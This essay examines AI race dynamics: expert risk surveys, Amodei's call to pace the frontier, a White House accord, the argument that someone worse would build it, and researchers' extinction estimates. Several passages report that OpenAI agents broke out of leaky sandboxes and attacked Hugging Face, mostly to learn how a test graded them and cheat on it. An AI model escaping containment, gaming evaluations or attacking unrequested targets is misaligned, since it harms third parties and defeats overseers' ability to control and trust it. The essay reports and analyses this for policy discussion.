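Researchers who study AI risks regard competition as one of the main dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24.

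"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they lowered that to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. They apparently think ordinary policy could do a lot about racing.

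The survey counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial damage, which is much less severe than human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Because the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of companies releasing unsafe systems, the experts were judging how much harm such a race would do. Their answers are not evidence that competition makes companies less careful. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most popular choices.

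The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strong incentive for a developer to cut corners on testing if doing so could put it in the lead. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that companies may face a trade-off between speed and reducing risk. Nobody has established how much safety work companies drop because of it. In 2025, while competing intensely, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. That looks like evidence against a race to the bottom, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well such plans work in practice, partly because companies report few incidents.

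They also describe how competition could lower standards without anyone deciding to be careless. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing models. If one company releases a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a second company can release a similar model and conclude that it has added almost no danger. Each release makes the next easier to justify, even if no company would have accepted the total risk at the start.

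### The proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

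On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically and attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

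His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
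3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Only the first step is unconditional, and it does not require a company to slow its development. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so inspection is more useful than it may seem.

The other company heads responded quickly. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman also said companies did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law to start reassuring the public. That removed one excuse for waiting,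 but Altman was talking about safety requirements, which a company can meet without slowing down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against letting a few organisations control the technology.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A shared limit on the pace of development does tend to protect whoever is ahead, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want one. But this does not explain why companies that were behind supported the idea. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or they may have seen little harm in supporting a proposal that committed them to nothing.

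### What the companies signed

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to make sure problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

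The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and none of the limits on speed in his second. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". In June, Amodei had wanted much stricter rules, with a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and compulsory testing of frontier models. The companies may have settled for the accord because it was all the government would offer, so their signatures do not show that they would have refused a binding rule.

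CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates on 3 December for carrying out the promises. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. In September, Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, the minimum standards would be due about four and a half months into that period.

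### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI is the clearest case of actual restraint. It stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express. In mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while the company prepared new safeguards. OpenAI did this without a promise from any rival, so competition does not rule out every unilateral pause. But two weeks is about 4% of a year, the shorter of the two delays Amodei hoped for. An embarrassing accident had also just given OpenAI reasons to stop that its rivals did not share.

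The release of GPT-6 Astra does not prove that the calls for pacing were insincere. OpenAI had begun training the model before Amodei published his essay, and he had said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, which he expected would still seem fast. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a company could hold back considerably and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.

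This makes pacing hard to detect from outside. Benchmark scores and release dates show how fast a company moved, but not how fast it could have moved. Evaluators inside a company could see whether it left computers idle or moved them to safety research, how long it kept a finished model for testing, and whether it ever cancelled a training run it could afford. They could also see whether it sped up when a competitor paused, which would help to distinguish a firm racing for profit from one racing out of fear.

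For now, the companies' conduct fits the racing explanation reasonably well. They described the danger, said nobody could slow down much alone, asked for a common rule and kept building when they didn't get one. But a company seeking profit could have done the same if it expected no rule. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing how a company responds to an enforceable limit that also covers its main rivals, and nobody has yet offered the companies one.

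The government has left the initiative to the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people at the AI companies had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Finance.ua's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ* reports that Trump criticised company heads who wanted to slow down and said that excessive restrictions could bankrupt American firms. The companies say they cannot coordinate without the government, while the government tells them to regulate themselves. As long as neither changes its position, a common speed limit is unlikely, even if every company would accept one.

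### Whether the United States and China are racing

All six companies that signed the accord are American, and an agreement among them would cover much of the frontier. The usual objection is that China would then catch up. This objection is strongest if both countries are trying to build the most powerful AI first, and if the United States would lose something important by slowing down.

The American government openly says it is in a race. An executive order of December 2025 made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy and directed officials to challenge state laws that hindered it, according to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*. At the signing of the accord, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably not" a second place. Jay Clayton, who leads a White House task force on AI risks, said the president wanted to make sure the country stayed ahead in superintelligence.

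American policy has mostly matched these words, although China is not the only possible reason. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the AI industry. Companies that want less regulation have a reason to talk about China whether or not China is close behind.

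China's stated aims are ambitious but somewhat different. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on using AI throughout industry, science and public services, which a country could do with good, cheap models and without building AI that could rival humanity. But some Chinese companies want to go further. DeepSeek, for example, aims to build artificial general intelligence. China also has its own framework for governing AI safety.

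Spending gives only a rough idea of the gap between American and Chinese AI developers. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are about $70 billion. Neither figure measures a national effort to win a race, since both companies are also investing to serve paying customers. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that American developers produced about 64% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers about 24%. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they don't show how close the two countries' best models are.

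Two common American claims, that the country has a large lead and that it cannot risk slowing down, are in some tension. Trump said in autumn 2026 that the United States had "a very big lead". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows the front-runner to take more precautions. Someone who holds both views could reply that the lead might shrink quickly, because Chinese companies could copy methods, steal AI models or obtain better chips. That possibility is a stronger reason to limit the length of a pause and protect AI models during it than to refuse to pause at all.

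### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of the race explanation argue that politicians and company heads help cause the race they describe. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several works on this danger, including a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric of an AI race. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States built more missiles in response, although it later turned out to have been ahead.

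The effect of talk depends on the kind of game the countries are playing. It makes little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, a speech that destroys each side's trust in the other's restraint can start a race that neither side wanted. Leaders can also change the game itself by persuading people that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, which makes coming second look worse and a risky sprint look more reasonable.

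Amodei's own writing shows how hard it is to avoid this. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In September he asked the world to slow down without sacrificing the American lead. That condition makes the plan acceptable to an American official, but a Chinese official who shared all of Amodei's fears might still reject it as a request to stay in second place. China's reported rejection is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse any terms for slowing down.

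The critics have not shown that changing the language would be enough. American and Chinese companies would still compete for customers, and both countries' militaries would still want better weapons. But race talk does make it harder to discover what each government would do if the other made a serious offer. Trump has said he does not intend to work with Xi Jinping on AI.

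## The argument that someone worse would build it

A developer can agree that racing is dangerous and still defend joining the race by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the danger of AI to wide public attention, explained this *replacement argument* with the ring of power from *The Lord of the Rings*. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he described a company that sees a rival carrying the ring, concludes that neither it nor any political action can stop the rival, and decides to build the technology first and do it safely.

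### The premises in numbers

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. The developer would be more careful than whoever would lead without it.
3. A company at the frontier can influence its rivals, governments and safety research.
4. One more company in the race does not speed it up much.

Suppose a newcomer has a chance *q* of displacing a worse leader. The risk of catastrophe is *R* if the worse leader stays in front and *r* if the newcomer takes over, and the extra competition adds *a* to the risk in either case. Entry makes a catastrophe less likely if

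*q* × (*R* − *r*) > *a*.

If a newcomer has a 25% chance of displacing a worse developer, and the risk is 20% with that developer in the lead but 12% with the newcomer, entry lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. If the extra competition adds 3 points because everyone has less time for safety work, entry does more harm than good. The newcomer would need a 37.5% chance of taking the lead to break even.

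The last three rows of this table each change one assumption in the second row.

| Assumptions | Risk without the newcomer | Risk with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra competition adds nothing | 20% | 18% |
| Extra competition adds 3 points | 20% | 21% |
| The newcomer's own risk is 16%, not 12% | 20% | 22% |
| The newcomer's safety research removes 2 points, whoever leads | 20% | 19% |
| Without the newcomer, there is a 1 in 5 chance that nobody builds the AI | 16% | 21% |

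Entry can still be justified if the newcomer never leads, because its research does good when rivals adopt it. The case is weakest when there was a real chance that nobody would have built the AI. A founder who treated the 80% chance in the last row that someone else would build it as a certainty would overlook four of the five points that entry adds. Founders can also affect that chance, since someone with the money and reputation to start an AI company could use them to campaign for a ban instead.

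Extra competition could add much more than 3 points, as it does in Gan's model of the race. Founders have to estimate all these quantities themselves. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and people who want to build AI are likely to overrate their own care.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December.

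The founders planned safeguards to make their project more careful than Google's. Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that researchers' financial rewards not depend on what they built. He also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk worried about power as well as accidents. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he believed its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. A rival can be worse because it is more likely to lose control of its AI, or because it would use an obedient AI badly. The calculation above covers only loss of control. A founder who mainly fears a dictatorship might accept a higher risk of catastrophe to stop a rival from gaining that power.

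The same fear divided the founders. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that Musk's proposed terms would let him become a dictator instead. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had influenced their decisions. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

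According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had criticised him for putting humanity's survival above AI's. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared vision to make money, so the verdict did not address whether founding OpenAI made the world safer.

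In January 2016 someone warned Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that its plan to publish its work could increase the danger from AI. His co-founder Sutskever answered that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to powerful AI, and that openness would help with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind for researchers. Altman had heard that DeepMind would make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's first researchers, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched.

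Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that OpenAI could not afford to compete seriously with Google, and that continuing to publish its research might make things worse by giving Google free advances. Musk agreed, and wrote in one email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune (2024). The founders had wanted to provide an alternative to a rich and powerful company, and found that they would need a similar amount of money to do so.

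These messages are better evidence of motive than a press release, because the founders wrote them in private. Altman named the rival he feared, as one would expect if the replacement argument motivated him. But the founders also wanted money and control, and the emails do not show how much each motive mattered.

### Anthropic and the fear of OpenAI

Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2017 and feared that AI companies would neglect safety in an arms race. Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei told a podcast he hoped the companies could learn to cooperate. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic,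 which they intended to be more careful.

Anthropic's staff still argue that someone worse would build it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon said staff understand the risks but feel locked in a race because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good to slow down AI that improves itself, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson calls this kind of reasoning unfalsifiable and circular, and asks why an explosion of machine intelligence would be safer if it started at Anthropic.

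How much a developer's care reduces the risk depends on what makes AI dangerous. Care helps a lot if the main danger is avoidable mistakes, such as poor security or rushed tests. It helps much less if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because a careful company and a careless one would then face nearly the same risk. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour.

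Anthropic's record of carefulness is mixed. In autumn 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that made him doubt the company, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list in the company's favour, including support for a California safety law, strict filters on biological information, a delay to the powerful model Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, who discusses both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions Amodei mentioned involved sacrifices.

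Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but he thinks this is partly luck.

Calvin's list also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, a company must lead to have much influence, but leading also speeds up the race by giving its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic's position did help in September, when Altman promised outside evaluators the same access that Amodei had offered them. But its place at the front is justified only if the benefits of such influence outweigh the pressure Anthropic puts on everyone else.

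### Whether an employee should leave

Employees face the same question on a smaller scale. Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to CTV News. He resigned on 8 September 2026, after four months there.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the whistleblower left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, although he still has equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described colleagues who had accepted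 that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

NDTV published a prediction that companies will replace staff who quit over safety. Suppose a researcher is one of 50 on a team, and the company takes three months to hire someone equally good. The team loses half a percent of a year's work, so quitting has almost no direct effect. Staying also has almost no effect, because someone that easy to replace cannot be vital to making the company safe.

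The case for staying therefore depends on the job. A conscientious safety researcher might notice a danger that a replacement would miss, whereas pretraining work makes models more capable in much the same way whether the researcher is conscientious or careless.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he also wrote that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

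These remarks suggest a reason to stay for now: the current work is not yet very dangerous, and someone has to find a plan before it is. That reason weakens as self-improving AI gets closer, and Hubinger believes it is arriving faster than Anthropic expected. His case would be more convincing if he said at what point he would leave.

Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. His own solution was to join METR, the outside evaluator. He doubts that governments will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the most advanced systems are doing.

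On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier developers altogether. He grants that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. He rejects each company's claim that only it would deploy AI morally. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

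Bengio wants some of these researchers to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He points out that LawZero answers to no shareholders. OpenAI's founders said much the same in 2015, before they decided they needed billions. LawZero may resist that pressure better because it is not trying to win the same race, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But Bengio also plans to raise billions, and he has yet to show that his design is safer.

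A mass departure could backfire. The people most likely to answer Bengio's call are those who care most about safety, so the company that employs the most of them would lose the most people. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, losing those employees would make it less careful.

Staff who stay can also use the threat of leaving. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure works partly because companies fear losing talent. OpenAI's staff had that power in 2023, when they helped bring Altman back. Coxon asked researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

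His own resignation had an effect mainly because it was public. Olson reports that his post had nearly 150 million views. Fortune (2026) counts the resignation as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023, and notes that it differed from the others partly because Hubinger publicly supported it. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days later, though he gave other reasons for it.

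Later departures may attract less attention. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October and admitted that such warnings had become "something of a cliché". Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that he argued AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants, with careful planning and several layers of protection against human error.

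### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Some critics doubt that company leaders believe their own warnings. Alexander describes three versions of this accusation. Companies might be advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would surely be able to do a customer's paperwork. They might want to distract people from nearer harms, such as plagiarism and water use. Or they might be seeking *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation to their own advantage, for example through rules that only large companies can satisfy. Nafeez Ahmed (2026) makes the third accusation in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, arguing that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on their smaller rivals.

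Alexander replies that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman's email to Musk also predates OpenAI. Alexander adds that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. If warnings of extinction were good for business, LeCun would have a reason to issue them too.

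Coxon's account also counts against the advertising theory. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). People exaggerating to sell a product would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger means what he says and was working on these problems long before there was money in them. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, where Coxon found it harder to tell what executives really thought, partly because leaks discouraged candid discussion.

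A sincere belief can still be commercially or politically useful. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter about AI regulation until the new organisation was under way. He could then present it as the thoughts of someone who was building AI and had considered what limits the world needed. This shows that he was thinking about how to present his concerns before OpenAI had launched, though it does not make the letter dishonest.

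Sincerity does not rule out regulatory capture either, because someone who believes that rivals are less careful has an honest reason to want rules that favour their own company. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which, as Wiblin describes it, the government could halt the training of a model only by convincing a single court in Washington of an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. These provisions would have protected Anthropic from some of the strictest controls, though they would not have crushed smaller competitors. thezvi considers the bill stronger in some ways than the rival FRONTIER Act and weaker in others.

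### Sincere belief and sound argument

Founders may sincerely believe that someone worse would build the technology if they didn't, but they may be wrong. If they overrate their own care, they can make a catastrophe more likely. A founder who doesn't believe this argument can still make a catastrophe less likely by building a safer system for commercial reasons.

In January 2018 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, thought it was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached the front of the field, so the chance that newcomers would displace Google was far from negligible.

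The other premises have much less support. The agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, whose founders had set out to be safer than Google. OpenAI also joined Google in the race instead of replacing it, and became the less careful rival that Anthropic's founders wanted to improve on. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched another competitor, xAI, in 2023, according to PBS.

A founder deciding whether to enter should therefore count the companies that may follow. Suppose one new company leads to two more, and each of the three adds 3 points of risk through competition, as in the earlier example, for a total of 9. Even if the first company were perfectly safe, a 25% chance of taking the lead would remove only 5 points, so the later companies would have to offset the other 4 with safety gains of their own.

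Nobody can know what Google would have done without OpenAI. It might have moved more slowly and spent longer on safety, or it might have gained the kind of power that Musk feared. But a company that relies on the replacement argument today can answer Olson's charge that its reasoning is unfalsifiable by naming the rivals it fears, estimating how much safer it is than they are, and stating in advance what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic did part of this when it committed to slow down or stop on its own, but it later abandoned that commitment.

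## What the builders believe about the danger

Some people who build AI that could rival humanity don't think it is dangerous, which is the simplest explanation for why they build it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million doesn't need a race or replacement argument to justify the work. Other builders put the chance at one in ten or higher and build it anyway.

### Builders and scholars who expect no rival

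Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Fortune reported on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence helps an animal or machine reach a goal but does not supply the goal. People often want to dominate others because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they do not need a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador accept that robot armies might fight a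 world war, but they expect humans to remain in command.

People who give the main reply accept most of this, because instrumental convergence requires a goal but no instinct to dominate. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an investigation which found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test would grade them and to cheat on it.

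Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blames such incidents on leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep the agents away from outside computers. A better sandbox would probably have prevented this attack. But an agent needs only one gap to escape, and more capable agents will be better at finding gaps. LeCun's diagnosis is therefore reassuring only if people can keep building sandboxes that hold much stronger systems.

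The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise for different reasons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which will change society greatly but gradually and under human control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible. It also denies that people could make AI safe enough by controlling it without first aligning its goals with human goals.

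Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect slow adoption in places such as hospitals, where new treatments need trials and staff need training. But long before most businesses adopt it, a system inside an AI company could help design its successor, as Amodei says is already happening, or break into other computers. AI could therefore be a normal technology for most of the economy and still become a rival to humanity.

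LeCun's beliefs are enough to explain why he builds AI, but they do little to explain why Amodei does. Amodei, whom LeCun calls "deluded", thinks the danger is severe.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), Grace's team emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the incidents and resignations of summer 2026.

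One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 49% put the risk below 10%, 25% between 10% and 25%, and 26% at 25% or more.

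Not all the researchers who believed AI is dangerous wanted its development to slow down. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more, at least a sixth of all the researchers probably saw that much risk without favouring a slower pace. Some of them may expect large benefits, or think a slowdown would bring dangers of its own. The survey also found that 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

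Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so worried researchers could be over-represented. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts discusses the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had thought little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Activists therefore did not produce that result, although people who dislike such surveys might never have opened this one.

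In the 2024 answers, roughly 760 people put the risk at 10% or more. Even if every researcher who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, those 760 would make up nearly 4% of everyone invited.

The wording of the question affects the answers. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median was 10% when the question named people's failure to control AI as the cause and 5% when it allowed any cause, even though one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Different people answered the two versions, but the inconsistency still suggests that many of the answers were rough impressions. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the question's framing.

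In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

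More recent evidence is thin. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

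These surveys mostly describe the wider field. Grace's team thinks its sample probably includes too few people from frontier developers, because those companies have been publishing less in the conferences and journals it drew the sample from.

### Estimates by company leaders and staff

Company leaders and staff have given estimates of the danger in interviews and online posts. The figures from Hubinger, Irving and Williams in the table below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Nanda called his own estimate "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* in The Jerusalem Post.

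| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
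| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None |

The periods make a large difference. Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year and Williams's is about 33%. Irving's 50% can't be converted to a yearly rate because he gave no period.

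Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. Suppose Williams thinks there is an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk from 70% to 10%. His overall estimate would then be 40%. Even if Kokotajlo and LeCun agreed about how dangerous superintelligence would be, they could still disagree about extinction, largely because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence soon and LeCun doesn't.

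The outcomes differ too. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a lasting dictatorship or a war that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of predictions about AI, asked its panel about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

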